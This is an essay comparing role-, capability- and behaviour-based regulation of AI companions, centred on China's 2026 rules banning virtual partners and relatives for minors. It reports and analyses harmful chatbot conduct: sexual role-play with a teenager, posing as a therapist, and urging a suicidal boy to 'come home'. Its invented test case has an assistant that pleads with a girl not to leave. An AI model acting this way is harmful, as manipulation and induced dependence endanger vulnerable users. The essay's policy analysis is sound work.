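# Regulating AI companions by the relationship role they play rather than by their capabilities

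## What AI companions are and what a law about them can regulate

An AI companion is an AI system that people use for an ongoing social or emotional relationship. Some apps, such as Character.AI in the United States and Xingye in China, are built around characters to talk to. But people also form such relationships with ordinary chatbots not marketed as companions, so the term describes a use rather than a kind of product. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* reports that Chinese users have made virtual lovers modelled on television characters, recreated dead relatives with custom voices and treated chatbots as long-term confidants. A 22-year-old designer in ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* wanted something closer to a mentor. She had moved to a new city for her first job, knew nobody her own age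 there, and needed "someone experienced who could tolerate me".

Legislators began writing rules specifically for AI companions in 2025, when New York and California passed laws. China's first rules on the subject took effect on 15 July 2026. Each jurisdiction had to decide whether to regulate these systems by the role they play in someone's life, by what they are able to do, or by what they do in a given conversation.

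### How a companion works

An AI companion is built on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Before the user's first message, the provider (the company that offers the system to the public) inserts an instruction that the user normally never sees. This instruction describes a character, called the persona, with a name, a temperament, a way of speaking and a relationship to the user. The model then produces the replies that such a character would plausibly give.

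The same AI model can play different relationship roles depending on a few lines of instructions placed before the conversation. Suppose a pupil types that she has failed a maths test and feels stupid. A model instructed to act as a patient tutor will probably ask which questions went wrong and start on the first, while one instructed to act as a devoted boyfriend will probably call her clever and ask about her day. As a counsellor, it will probably ask how long she has felt this way. Pupils also use AI for more than one purpose. In a survey of what school pupils do with AI, reported in the Chinese state newspaper People's Daily (人民日报, *AI成为未成年人“聊天搭子”，如何引导*, 2026), 71.0% chose homework and 35.2% chose chatting or confiding.

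Users as well as providers can write personas. On Character.AI, any user can create a character by entering a name, a tagline, a short description, a greeting and a longer free-text definition, often with sample dialogue, and can then publish it for others to talk to. The creator cannot read those conversations. A user can also ask a chatbot in the middle of a conversation to be her boyfriend. The model continues a text that includes the conversation so far, so her request has much the same effect as the provider's instruction, unless the provider has trained the model to decline.

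Memory is a separate component from the language model, which on its own retains nothing between sessions. The software around the model stores past messages or short notes about the user, selects those that seem relevant when she returns, and gives them to the model with her new message. If a stored note says that she quarrelled with her mother on Tuesday, a reply on Friday can include a question about how things are at home. If another says that she likes the assistant to act as her boyfriend, it can continue in that role without her having to ask again.

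In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, the Fudan University researcher 辛 (2026) gives a theoretical account of how these parts together produce attachment, based on other researchers' work rather than on measurement. In this account, the persona supplies a recognisable character, and long-term memory keeps that character and its emotional tone consistent. Training on human feedback, in which people rate replies and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer, moves its emotional expression towards what users hope to hear. Because the responses are steady, well fitted to the user and free of friction, the user comes to trust them and discloses more. Many products also add a synthetic voice or a picture, which changes how the companion comes across, but its distinct identity comes mostly from the persona and the memory.

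Companion features appear well outside companion apps, so market figures depend heavily on what one counts. Citing the analytics firm Appfigures, 辛 puts the number of active, revenue-earning companion apps worldwide at 337 in July 2025, with $221 million in consumer spending between them. In China, AI social apps drew 71.9 million monthly users in August 2025, against more than 650 million for AI search engines and assistants, according to Caixin's *China’s AI Companions Struggle to Turn Intimacy Into Industry* (2025). The second group includes an unknown number of people who use a general-purpose assistant, meaning a chatbot offered for many tasks and not marketed as a companion, as others use a companion app. Doubao, an assistant with over 300 million monthly users according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*, had a persona feature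 until July 2026. An Xu, a lonely 15-year-old in Shanghai whom Siu, Osawa and Yang interviewed for the technology publication The Information, relied on it to exchange text and voice messages with a companion that appeared on her phone as a picture of a boy.

### Role, capability and behaviour

A role-based rule applies to an AI system because of the role it plays for the user, such as partner, relative or therapist. Schools commonly forbid teachers to date pupils, and it is no defence that the teacher was considerate or the pupil willing, because the rule forbids the relationship itself. An equivalent rule for AI would forbid a chatbot to act as a child's boyfriend, however gently it did so.

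A capability-based rule applies to a system because of what it can do, regardless of how it is used. If a country requires insurance for every scooter that can exceed 25 kilometres an hour, an owner who never rides above ten must still buy it. Similarly, a law might cover every chatbot that can sustain a relationship across several sessions, including one that a particular user only asks for recipes.

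A behaviour-based rule regulates conduct in the conversation. For example, a doorstep seller must leave when the householder tells him to, whatever he is selling. A similar rule for AI could forbid a system from pleading with a user who wants to leave, and it would apply to a tutor persona as much as a romantic one.

The same product may well violate rules on capability, conduct and role, but an inspector would need different evidence for each. Capability is the easiest to check, because a tester can open an account, return the next day and see whether the system continues from the earlier conversation. Checking conduct requires transcripts, from real users or from trial conversations, and someone then has to judge whether a goodnight message is affectionate or pleading. A role can be obvious, as when an app advertises a virtual girlfriend, but it can also appear only in one user's request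 and the notes that the software has stored about her.

### Trigger and duty

Most real laws mix the three types, which makes them easy to misdescribe. It helps to separate a law's trigger, meaning the systems it covers, from its duty, meaning what it requires of them. *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, from the American think tank Future of Privacy Forum, treats the scope of California's law separately from its requirements. The scope depends largely on capability, since the law covers systems able to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. But several of the requirements concern what the system produces, for instance in response to talk of suicide.

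China's rules combine the types differently. They cover "anthropomorphic interaction services", which are AI services that simulate a person's traits to provide continuing emotional interaction, whatever role the AI plays. Services without such interaction, such as customer service or work assistants, are excluded, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. One of the duties the rules impose is role-based, a ban on virtual partners and relatives for minors, which Sixth Tone lists alongside bans on conduct such as emotional manipulation.

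A law that seems strict can have little effect if its trigger and duty don't match. For example, a law that covers only products sold as companions and forbids them to discourage users from leaving would not apply to a homework assistant that begs a pupil to stay online. A law that covers every chatbot but forbids only romantic roles for minors would apply to the homework assistant, but would still allow it to present itself as the pupil's best friend and beg her to stay in the same words.

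China is still debating how precisely a law can define what triggers it. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, point out that the draft rules of December 2025 could be read to cover nearly every public chatbot. They suggest that regulators might target a type of behaviour instead of a product category, and they describe a proposal by Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who sits on the committee that writes China's technical standards in this area. Hong would classify a dialogue as emotional interaction if it met two of three conditions: the system is running an emotion-recognition function, the results of that function affect its output, and it writes in a "structured empathetic style". Under this approach, the law could cover an assistant in one dialogue but not in the next.

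董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, a social science journal article on the final rules, look at the service as a whole. They would cover services whose main function or feature is to build, maintain or strengthen a lasting emotional relationship, and would expressly exclude auxiliary tools for tasks such as explaining schoolwork. They worry that a vague definition would subject low-risk products to strict regulation and spread the regulator's attention too thin. The worry is reasonable, but their test seems poorly suited to a general assistant that has become one person's boyfriend while remaining a search tool for everyone else. Hong's test would probably cover that assistant, though someone would have to classify conversations one by one.

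### The incidents that moved legislators

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after using Character.AI for about ten months. His mother, Megan Garcia, learned only after his death of his relationship with a persona named after the *Game of Thrones* character Daenerys "Dany" Targaryen, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. In the months before he died, he left his school basketball team, his grades fell and he kept to his room. Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, told a US Senate subcommittee that the chatbot had engaged in sexual role-play with him, presented itself as a romantic partner and posed as a licensed psychotherapist. When he confided suicidal thoughts, she said, it never told him that it was not human and that he should talk to a person who could help. On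 his last night, he wrote to the chatbot about coming home to it, and it urged him to do so.

This account comes from a bereaved parent who was suing the company. The suit has since settled, so no trial tested the account, and nobody has established how much the chatbot contributed to the child's death. The case suggests different laws depending on which facts legislators focus on. Those who focus on a child having an artificial girlfriend will want to forbid the role. Those who focus on the sexual messages and the final reply will want to forbid conduct, and those who focus on the platform's lack of a procedure for suicidal users will want to require one for every system capable of drawing people in like this. Singer and Sheehan report that Chinese policy discussions frequently cite the case.

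On 19 June 2025, the Shanghai internet regulator summoned the operator of a popular companion app over vulgar and inappropriate content, according to MLex's *China AI chatbot operator summoned by Shanghai regulator over content moderation failures* (2025), which calls the app "Dreamland AI". This is apparently Zhumengdao, whose operator Caixin says Shanghai summoned that month over sexually suggestive material. 董 and 汪, citing Chinese state media, write that AI chat apps such as Zhumengdao had induced a ten-year-old girl to cut her wrist, though their wording leaves some doubt about which app she was using. The regulator's stated complaint concerned content and its moderation, not the relationship the characters claimed to have with children.

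After the summons, reporters from the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily tried several companion apps, including Zhumengdao, and found that a user could skip the "youth mode" with one tap. On 13 July 2026, two days before the national rules took effect, Zhumengdao announced that it would improve its youth mode, identity checks and content review, according to the newspaper's follow-up report, *南都AI伴侣乱象调查续* (彭, 2026).

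Some early evidence pointed to benefits. The Future of Privacy Forum mentions a Stanford study of young adults who used a companion chatbot, in which 3% said it had at least temporarily stopped their suicidal thoughts. The alarming cases were also not limited to companion apps. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide, had formed a relationship with ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, according to his father's Senate testimony, which Jarvis (2025) discusses in *Chatbots Are Hurting Kids. Here's What We Can Do*.

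### A test case

The laws are easier to compare against one fixed set of facts. The following case is invented.

A 16-year-old girl uses a general-purpose assistant with memory. Its provider does not market it as a companion and has given it no romantic persona. She asks it to be her boyfriend, and it agrees. Over the following weeks, it recalls things she has confided and tells her it missed her. When she says goodnight, it pleads with her to stay. A variant of the case differs only in that the user is 30.

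The case is plausible. An Xu's companion also ran inside a general assistant, and 辛 cites Harvard Business School research on companion chatbots that try to make users feel guilty or pressure them emotionally when they say goodbye. The case is useful mainly because the three types of rule apply to it at different times. A capability-based trigger covers the assistant before the girl first uses it, because it already has memory. The assistant breaks a role-based ban on the evening it agrees to be her boyfriend, before anything harmful has happened. A behaviour-based ban on discouraging users from leaving doesn't apply until she tries to say goodnight, which may be weeks later, when she may already depend on the assistant.

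The case leaves open whether the provider knows how old the girl is. She may have given a false birth date, or nobody may have asked. Applying a rule that protects only minors requires some form of age assurance, meaning a method of establishing or estimating whether a user is a minor, to distinguish the girl from the woman of 30. The rule does not apply to the woman in the variant, although the assistant sends her the same messages word for word.

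## The arguments for and against tying rules to the relationship role

A pupil would probably think nothing of "I missed you last night" from her boyfriend, but would be alarmed to hear it from her maths teacher. The case for role-based rules starts from this difference. If people judge the same words differently depending on the relationship, a law based only on the words or only on the technology leaves out a factor that matters.

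### Norms that depend on the relationship

*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) sets out a theory behind this intuition, using a psychological model in which relationships serve four functions. Care means helping someone in need without expecting a specific benefit in return. Transaction means exchanging benefits while each side keeps track of what is owed. Hierarchy coordinates people with unequal authority, and mating covers sexual and romantic bonds. Each type of relationship calls for some of these functions and forbids others, more or less strongly. Parents owe young children a great deal of care and have authority over them, and most societies strictly forbid mating between them. Romantic partners owe each other care, expect romance and usually avoid tracking what each owes the other. A boss and an employee exchange work for pay within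 a hierarchy, so a sexual remark that a partner might welcome is objectionable from the boss.

The same reasoning applies to a chatbot. In one of their examples, a user writes that she is lonely, depressed and has nobody to talk to. The chatbot replies that it has to change the subject and she should look for help elsewhere. This reply would look like a malfunction in a wellness app's mental health screener, but it could be a sensible limit for a maths tutor. A rule requiring every chatbot to engage with such a message would suit the screener but might push the tutor into work it can't do.

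Confidentiality also varies with the relationship. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues note in *The Code That Binds Us* (2024) that people tell a therapist things they would not tell a shopkeeper they barely know. The role therefore affects what a user discloses and how she takes what she hears. This matters because a company is always behind the AI partner, and its relationship with the user is transactional. She has less reason to be wary of a boyfriend than of a salesman. Earp and colleagues worry that users of chatbots funded by advertising may take commercially motivated advice as coming from someone who cares about them.

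None of this proves that the law should enforce the norms. Earp and colleagues say explicitly that their model describes what people expect and doesn't show that those expectations are right. Norms for humans also may not apply to software. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, a philosophical paper from 2026, argues that norms of commitment and reconciliation presuppose, among other things, that each party's responses come from an independent source, which an AI companion's do not. Manzini and colleagues report that when the provider of the companion app Replika discontinued some features, one user felt that their partner had "got a lobotomy". Supporters of role-based rules can accept that AI companions lack this independence and reply that a system's inability to meet the obligations of a role is a reason to stop it from claiming the role.

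Users do seem to bring these norms to AI companions, though uncertainly. One woman interviewed for *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) described role-playing a date with her AI partner. When someone of the opposite sex approached in the scene, the AI chatted happily with the newcomer, and the woman felt it had been disloyal.

In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues asked 432 American adults to imagine a world ten years ahead and rate how the parties in seven kinds of relationship should behave. Some participants read about two humans, others about a human and a superintelligent AI. They often resisted applying norms of care and mating to the AI, even between partners or friends. But they rejected romance between teacher and student to about the same degree whether or not the teacher was an AI. Prohibitions may therefore carry over to AI more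 easily than expectations of affection, which would strengthen the case for role-based bans. However, this inference rests on one comparison, and the participants were imagining a future AI, not describing a companion they used.

### Licensed professions and clear labels

Medicine, law and psychotherapy already have role-based rules. Patients often can't tell good therapy from bad, and the damage from bad therapy may appear late, so the law controls who may act as a therapist instead of waiting to judge what each therapist says. The role also limits how therapists behave. Manzini and colleagues point out that therapists are friendly but take steps to keep emotional distance, and they suggest these professional norms as a template for AI assistants. Earp and colleagues would set strict boundaries for AI therapists and limit how far an AI teacher can become a child's friend. Utah's 2025 law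 on mental health chatbots similarly requires oversight from licensed professionals, according to ITIF's *AI Companions Risk Over Regulation With State Legislation* (2025).

The analogy with professional licensing fits AI therapists much better than AI partners, because a licence separates competent practitioners from incompetent ones, and nobody can be licensed as a romantic partner. A ban on virtual partners for minors is closer to the rule against teachers dating pupils, which rests on a judgement about power and vulnerability that is harder to extend to adults.

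Clare Huntington, a law professor at Columbia, draws on family law but does not call for banning particular roles. In *AI Companions and the Lessons of Family Law*, she argues that regulation must address people's drive to attach to others and the vulnerability that comes with it. She does not want the law to treat chatbots "like they're spouses and siblings and children", she says in Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment*.

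Another argument for role-based rules is practical: people can easily recognize a role. A parent can spot a virtual girlfriend in an app's catalogue, but few parents could say whether a chatbot is "excessively catering" to their child, which China's rules also forbid. Companies can also act quickly on a named role. Maoxiang, a companion app owned by ByteDance, offers four characters in its minor mode, all of them teachers or study helpers, according to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships*. In Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), the Fudan researcher Xin Yanyan cites the ban on virtual partners and relatives for minors as an example of a clear red line. She adds that companies still need to turn the principles behind the rules into auditable product designs.

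### Roles that users create or companies rename

A law that only stops companies from advertising virtual partners would not cover the girl in the test case, because she asked for a boyfriend without the provider offering one. Manzini and colleagues observe that a user can form a relationship with any conversational assistant, such as when a young person learning to code begins confiding in the AI tutor. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's technology commission (JCOTS), concludes that it is "not meaningful from a policy standpoint" to separate AI companions from chatbots that people happen to use for companionship.

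Legislators can respond by making providers responsible for the roles their systems accept as well as those they offer. Earp and colleagues want systems to restate their role and its limits when a user tries to go beyond them. The assistant could have told the girl that it would help with her homework but would not be her boyfriend. This works for an explicit request, but less well if the relationship develops over weeks of confidences and nobody uses the word "boyfriend". The teenagers in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) used the same system for caregiving, role-play, working through emotions and rehearsing relationships. When use is that mixed, there may be no clear point at which a role begins.

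Companies can also change the label, for example by replacing a "boyfriend" with a "best friend" that has the same memory and sends the same messages. A careful law would still cover the renamed product because it would define the forbidden role by its content, such as flirting, sexual talk and declarations of love.

But the theory of relational norms suggests that this repair would only partly work. In the model that Earp and colleagues use, friendship and romance both involve care and tend to avoid keeping track of who owes what, so the main difference is mating. A provider could remove all the romance in good faith and still leave a friend that tells the girl it missed her and begs her to stay. If she becomes dependent because the system seems to care about her, the ban has not removed the cause. Extending the ban to friends would fix this, but it would then be hard to say how kind a homework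 helper may lawfully be.

### Role as a proxy for harm

The relabelling problem points to a more general objection, which is that the role is only a proxy for harmful conduct. The ban will therefore cover some harmless partners and miss some harmful tutors.

*Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence relevant to both sides of the argument. The study collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities about AI companions and extracted 8,207 accounts of interactions. It sorted the companions into ten roles, including soulmate, romantic partner, coach and guardian, and looked for signs of behavioural addiction in what people wrote. Romantic partners were often associated with using the AI to regulate mood (38%) and with strong attachment (15%). Coaches (25%) and guardians (19%) were more often associated with disruption of daily life, including damage to offline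 relationships.

The risks seem to differ by role, and Agarwal and colleagues conclude that designers should pay attention to role. But the roles that sound safest were more often linked to disrupted lives, and a ban on partners would not cover them. The evidence of causation is weak because the posts are self-reported, the researchers inferred the signs of addiction from the text, and people whose lives are already in disorder may be more likely to look for a coach.

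The relationship role can still be a useful proxy for harm that is hard to see until late. *我们还是理性人吗？* (辛 et al., 2026), a Fudan University report on American regulation, describes the risks of AI companions as building up over the course of a relationship and says they may not be visible in any single message. In the test case, a role-based ban could apply weeks before a ban on pleading. Whether applying the ban earlier is worth the errors depends on how closely the role tracks the harm.

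### Lost benefits and adult choice

A ban on a role removes its good uses along with its bad ones. Earp and colleagues suggest that romantic companions may give emotional support to people who have social anxiety, a history of trauma or no one nearby, and may let some users practise skills they later need with other people. A ban can also affect people who are grieving. Just Security reports that when Doubao and Qwen, China's two largest AI apps, closed their user-built personas in July 2026, some users mourned characters modelled on dead partners or relatives.

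That loss isn't clear evidence against role-based rules, though. China forbids virtual partners and relatives only for minors, but the closures affected adults too. Just Security traces the closures to the wider test of "sustained emotional interaction", which is unclear and which the rules largely leave companies to interpret. A narrow ban on named roles might have harmed adults less. The better reply to the objection is therefore to limit the ban to children or to roles such as therapist where a mistake can be grave.

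Another objection is that such rules limit adults' autonomy. A woman of 30 may decide for herself whether to have an AI boyfriend, just as she may choose a human one her friends dislike. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) accepts that people can reasonably disagree about what makes a good relationship with an assistant, so it sets only a minimal standard. Manzini and colleagues do the same, asking only that a relationship respect the user's benefit, personal growth, autonomy and need for care.

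辛 and colleagues challenge this objection's view of the user by asking whether the law can keep assuming that users are rational if a companion gradually weakens their ability to decide. Manzini and colleagues share part of this worry. They define emotional dependence as a state in which parting with the technology is hard or impossible, and say that it diminishes free and informed choice.

But human partners can also find it hard to part, so the same argument could cast doubt on intense relationships between people. The argument supports a ban on exploiting dependence more directly than a ban on having an AI partner. Earp and colleagues mention an intermediate option, in which competent users could authorise a system in advance to override their wishes in certain circumstances, as Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast. For instance, a user could set a bedtime for her companion to enforce.

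### The case for capability and behaviour rules

Capability-based rules avoid most disputes about labels. A provider can quickly stop calling its chatbot a boyfriend, but it can't easily remove memory and fluent conversation from a product that people value for both. Inspectors can also apply these rules without reading private messages.

Defining companions by capability makes the rules broad. ABA Journal's *State Regulation* quotes California's test of whether a system "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", which a good general-purpose assistant may well pass. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, calls the definition broad and lists exceptions for customer service, business tasks, video games and voice-command devices. JCOTS accepts the breadth because it attributes the risks to the underlying technology and to design features that all kinds of chatbot share. Covering a recipe assistant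 does little harm if the duties are light, such as having a procedure for suicidal users, but heavy duties would burden many products that nobody uses as a companion.

Behaviour-based rules target the harm more directly. A ban on companions pleading with users who want to leave would protect both the girl and the woman of 30 while leaving them free to keep the relationship. But it is hard to decide where the forbidden conduct begins. "Sleep well, I'll miss you" may be harmless when sent once and oppressive as the fifth message after the user has said goodnight. Manzini and colleagues place attachment on a spectrum that starts with something like a child's fondness for a toy, and they call for research into tests for emotional dependence.

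Such tests will have to account for large differences between people. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) reports that some users were distressed because their companion seemed to give them too little attention, while another was upset when a companion kept blaming the user's attachment patterns for difficulties in a romantic relationship. A rule that made companions cooler or more candid could hurt some of the people it was meant to help. JCOTS finds little evidence so far that particular design features cause harm across the population, though it thinks the observed risks still justify legislation.

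### Chinese values and American procedures

The choice between these rules also reflects different views of what the state should protect. 辛 compares China's draft rules of December 2025 with the New York and California laws. In her account, the American laws treat AI as a neutral tool and users as able to decide how far a relationship should go. They make sure users know they are talking to a machine and intervene mainly in extreme cases such as suicide. The Chinese draft treats users as vulnerable and as part of a network of family and social ties. It requires providers to build values into the design and forbids them to make replacing social contact a design goal.

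This helps explain why a ban on virtual partners fits more naturally into the Chinese approach. A legislator who forbids a role has to believe that some relationships are bad for some people, whatever the parties say to each other. A legislator can require a reminder every three hours that the chatbot is not human without believing this.

The contrast is slightly overstated, however. American bans on AI therapists also rest on a judgement about a role, and the Chinese rules include many procedural requirements, such as pop-up reminders and safety assessments. Politics shaped the American texts as well. California's bill originally required providers to take reasonable steps to avoid rewarding minors at unpredictable intervals, a technique associated with compulsive use. 辛 recounts that the clause was removed after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the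 evidence of addiction was too weak.

China's regulators also changed which roles they would forbid. The draft rules would have banned services that simulate an elderly user's relatives and allowed minors emotional companionship with a guardian's consent. The final rules dropped the ban for elderly users and forbade virtual partners and relatives for minors. Agreement that the state should protect relationships evidently didn't settle which roles to forbid, or for whom.

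Just Security focuses instead on the line between tools and relationships. Chinese companies have done the easy part by removing personas built for companionship and leaving the general assistant in place. But a writing assistant can become a confidant, and the rules offer no clear way to classify it. Just Security would regulate emotional dependence itself as the risk, at every age, though it admits that what is harmless comfort for one person can be dependency for another. It also contrasts China's checks before launch with American enforcement after the fact. Checks before launch suit roles that a company has written into its catalogue, but they can't reveal a role that a particular user will create later.

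### Three claims to test

Much of this disagreement is about facts. The case for role-based rules depends on a role adding risk beyond that of the system's behaviour. Researchers could test this by giving people companions that behave alike but present themselves in different roles, such as partner or tutor, and measuring how dependent users become. If companions that plead with users are as harmful when presented as tutors as when presented as boyfriends, banning the pleading would achieve most of what banning boyfriend companions could.

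Role-based rules also depend on companies, rather than users, assigning most of the roles. When a company writes the persona, a regulator can inspect it and order its removal. If most AI partners begin as a user's request to a general-purpose assistant, enforcing a ban on them requires the provider to monitor ordinary conversations, with a much greater loss of privacy. Product catalogues, users' accounts and chat logs can show whether companies or users assign the role more often.

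Finally, an outsider has to be able to tell which role a system is playing, and this may be difficult. Participants in *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) variously compared a chatbot to a close friend, a knowledgeable guide and a therapist. In *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), a study of knowledge workers, participants talked about AI as a tool but did not always treat it as one in their chat logs, where one praised it with "Excellent work!" Earp and colleagues propose that companies declare the role each system is meant to fill and that regulators survey users about the role they perceive, which would show how often the two differ. A stricter test would give the same transcripts to several trained readers. If they can't agree whether the chatbot is acting as a friend or a boyfriend, a provider can't reliably tell when it has broken the law.

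## China's ban on virtual partners and relatives for minors

Article 14 of China's Interim Measures on anthropomorphic interaction services bans providers from offering minors virtual relatives, virtual partners or other "virtual intimate relationships". The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued the Measures with four other government bodies on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The ban is one sentence in a document of 32 articles, most of which concern conduct, data and supervision. The law firm City-Yuwa (2026) has translated the full text into Japanese.

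Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), a report by the state news agency, links the rules to worries about children's attachment to AI. It cites a 2025 survey by the China Youth and Children Research Center of more than 8,500 minors, in which over 60% had used AI and more than one in five preferred to talk only to AI. Wang Zhechen, a psychology researcher at Fudan University, attributes the attachment of children and older people to AI's constant availability, endless patience and compliance. AI friends and tutors have these qualities as much as AI boyfriends do, so Wang's explanation supports limiting AI companionship in general more than it supports banning particular roles.

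### Which services the Measures cover

Under Article 2, the Measures cover any service that simulates a natural person's personality traits, ways of thinking and style of communication, and that has continuing emotional interaction with users, for example by offering care, companionship or support. This applies whatever the service's medium or role, so a virtual grandmother and a virtual colleague are covered on the same terms.

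The exclusion for customer service, work and study tools covers only those without continuing emotional interaction. A homework assistant that comforts the same pupil every night is therefore not exempt, even if its provider calls it a study tool. The exclusion does not narrow the definition, which already leaves out tools without continuing emotional interaction, so its main effect is probably to reassure companies that make ordinary tools.

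The Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Latham & Watkins think it unlikely that they extend to providers abroad, since the text does not mention such providers, while China's earlier rules on generative AI do. The draft also referred to the public within China, but Jia and Long (2025), two lawyers at the firm Han Kun, thought that its wording could include services offered from abroad. If Latham & Watkins are right, the ban does not protect a Chinese teenager who gains access to a foreign companion app.

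### What Article 14 requires

The ban covers everyone under 18, and Article 14 does not let parents waive it. For all other anthropomorphic interaction services, including AI companions that are neither partners nor relatives, the provider needs a guardian's consent only if the child is under 14.

Providers must also build a "minor mode" with time limits and regular reminders of reality. Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, see an overview of their child's use, block particular characters and limit spending. China already restricts the time minors spend on video games and requires mobile internet providers to offer a minor mode. Singer and Sheehan describe the rules as the first to apply this anti-addiction toolkit to AI.

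The ban depends on knowing which users are minors. Article 12 requires providers to collect users' ages at registration, along with other necessary information such as a guardian or emergency contact. Article 14 also requires them to take effective measures to identify minors while protecting their privacy, and to give users a way to contest the result. But the Measures do not specify a method of age assurance or an acceptable error rate. They also leave open whether a provider has broken the ban if a minor gains access to a virtual partner or relative despite the provider's reasonable efforts.

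### Rules on conduct

Several other articles apply regardless of the system's role, and most of them also protect adults. Article 8 forbids excessively catering to users and inducing emotional dependence or addiction in ways that damage their real relationships. It also forbids emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions and harms their rights and interests. Han Kun's *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026) gives improper steering of purchases and investment advice as examples.

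Both clauses include a result as well as the conduct. Under a literal reading, flattery that makes a user dependent is a violation only if it also damages the user's relationships with other people, which a regulator could rarely establish from a transcript. A separate clause on minors is easier to apply because it forbids content that *may* affect their physical or mental health, for instance by provoking extreme emotions.

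Article 10 bars providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. Evidence of a violation would be in product plans and staff targets. Even then, a company that rewards its team for longer conversations could deny that dependence was the goal. The article also requires providers to be able to warn users about over-dependence and guide them on emotional boundaries. An inspector could test that ability more directly.

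Article 13 requires two levels of response to a crisis. If a user shows extreme emotion, the system must produce calming messages and encourage her to seek help. If she clearly indicates suicide, self-harm or another threat to life, or is suffering a serious financial loss, the provider must intervene and promptly contact her guardian or emergency contact.

Article 18 requires providers to make clear to users that they are talking to an AI, and to repeat this prominently to those who show signs of excessive dependence. Providers must also remind all users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. A pupil who talks to a companion for 90 minutes before school and 90 minutes at night would probably never see the two-hour reminder.

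Article 19 is the most concrete of these rules. When a user asks to leave by button, voice or keyword, the service must stop promptly and must not obstruct her by continuing the interaction. A tester can check compliance by typing a request to leave and seeing whether the service stops, without having to prove harm.

### Assessments, app stores and fines

A provider must carry out a safety assessment when it launches an anthropomorphic interaction service or adds such functions to an existing product, and must send the report to the provincial internet regulator. Other triggers include reaching 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, and a major change in the service due to new technology. The assessment covers training data, crisis handling, users' ages and time spent, protections for minors and older people, and complaints. It has no heading for the roles the system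 plays, so a provider could perhaps complete it without disclosing how many of its characters are romantic partners.

The provincial regulator reviews the reports on paper every year and can inspect a company that has failed to do an assessment. App stores must check that an app has completed its assessment and filings, and must refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules. This gives the regulator a powerful way to block a product, but a store can check the assessment and filings without looking at any conversations. According to Han Kun, companion products may also need an expert ethics review under separate rules, although companies can skip this review if another approval process already covers ethics.

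If an existing law punishes a violation, the regulators apply that law. Otherwise they start with a warning or public criticism and an order to correct the problem, and they can require the provider to suspend new registrations. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they order it to stop the service and may add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine rises to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan if the violation endangers life or health and causes harm.

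The maximum fine, which Latham & Watkins put at about $30,000, is trivial for a company whose assistant has hundreds of millions of users. An order to stop the service is a far greater threat. The Measures require providers to handle complaints but create no private right of action, so the family of an injured child would have to rely on regulators or other laws. Singer and Sheehan contrast this central oversight with California's law, which lets users sue for damages.

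### How the draft changed

The CAC published its draft on 27 December 2025 and, according to the official notice, took comments until 25 January 2026. An English translation in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* shows how much the draft changed before April.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emotional interaction | Continuing emotional interaction, with examples of excluded tools |
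| Minors | Guardian's consent for emotional companionship up to 18 | Ban on virtual intimate relationships up to 18; guardian's consent for other services under 14 |
| Older users | Ban on simulating their relatives or people with specific relationships to them | Guidance, risk warnings and help, with no forbidden role |
| Suicide and self-harm | A human takes over the conversation; provider alerts guardian or emergency contact | Provider intervenes and alerts guardian or emergency contact |
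| Obstructing exit | Forbidden for emotional companionship services | Forbidden for all covered services |
| Training AI on conversations | Separate consent for all interaction data | Separate consent for sensitive personal information |
| Fines | No separate fines | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan |

The regulators do not appear to have explained publicly why they dropped the draft's Article 13 ban on simulating older users' relatives. Han Kun describes the final approach to older users as a combination of encouragement and constraint, since Article 6 encourages companionship services for them and Article 15 requires warnings and guidance.

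That describes the result but doesn't explain the change. One plausible reason is that the draft contradicted itself. It too encouraged AI companionship for older people but forbade companies to imitate the relatives a lonely person may miss most. The ban was also very broad, because "persons with specific relationships" could include an old friend or a former neighbour.

Dropping the ban carries a risk, since a fraudster could use an imitation of a grandson. Chen Bing (2026), a law professor at Nankai University, warns in *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用* that criminals may use virtual humans to defraud older people. The Measures address this risk through rules on conduct, which forbid manipulation and require providers to step in when a user faces serious financial loss.

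The draft would have let the parents of a 16-year-old approve an AI boyfriend or veto an AI best friend. The final text removes both powers, which makes the rules for minors stricter on virtual partners and looser on virtual friends.

The new age limit for consent fits better with Chinese data protection law, which requires a guardian's consent for children under 14. Geopolitechs had pointed out that the draft's limit of 18 would make companies follow two sets of consent rules for the same teenager. It also criticised a clause allowing guardians to have a minor's chat history deleted, because a companion might be a 16-year-old's only outlet for stress. The final text lets users delete their history and omits the clause about guardians.

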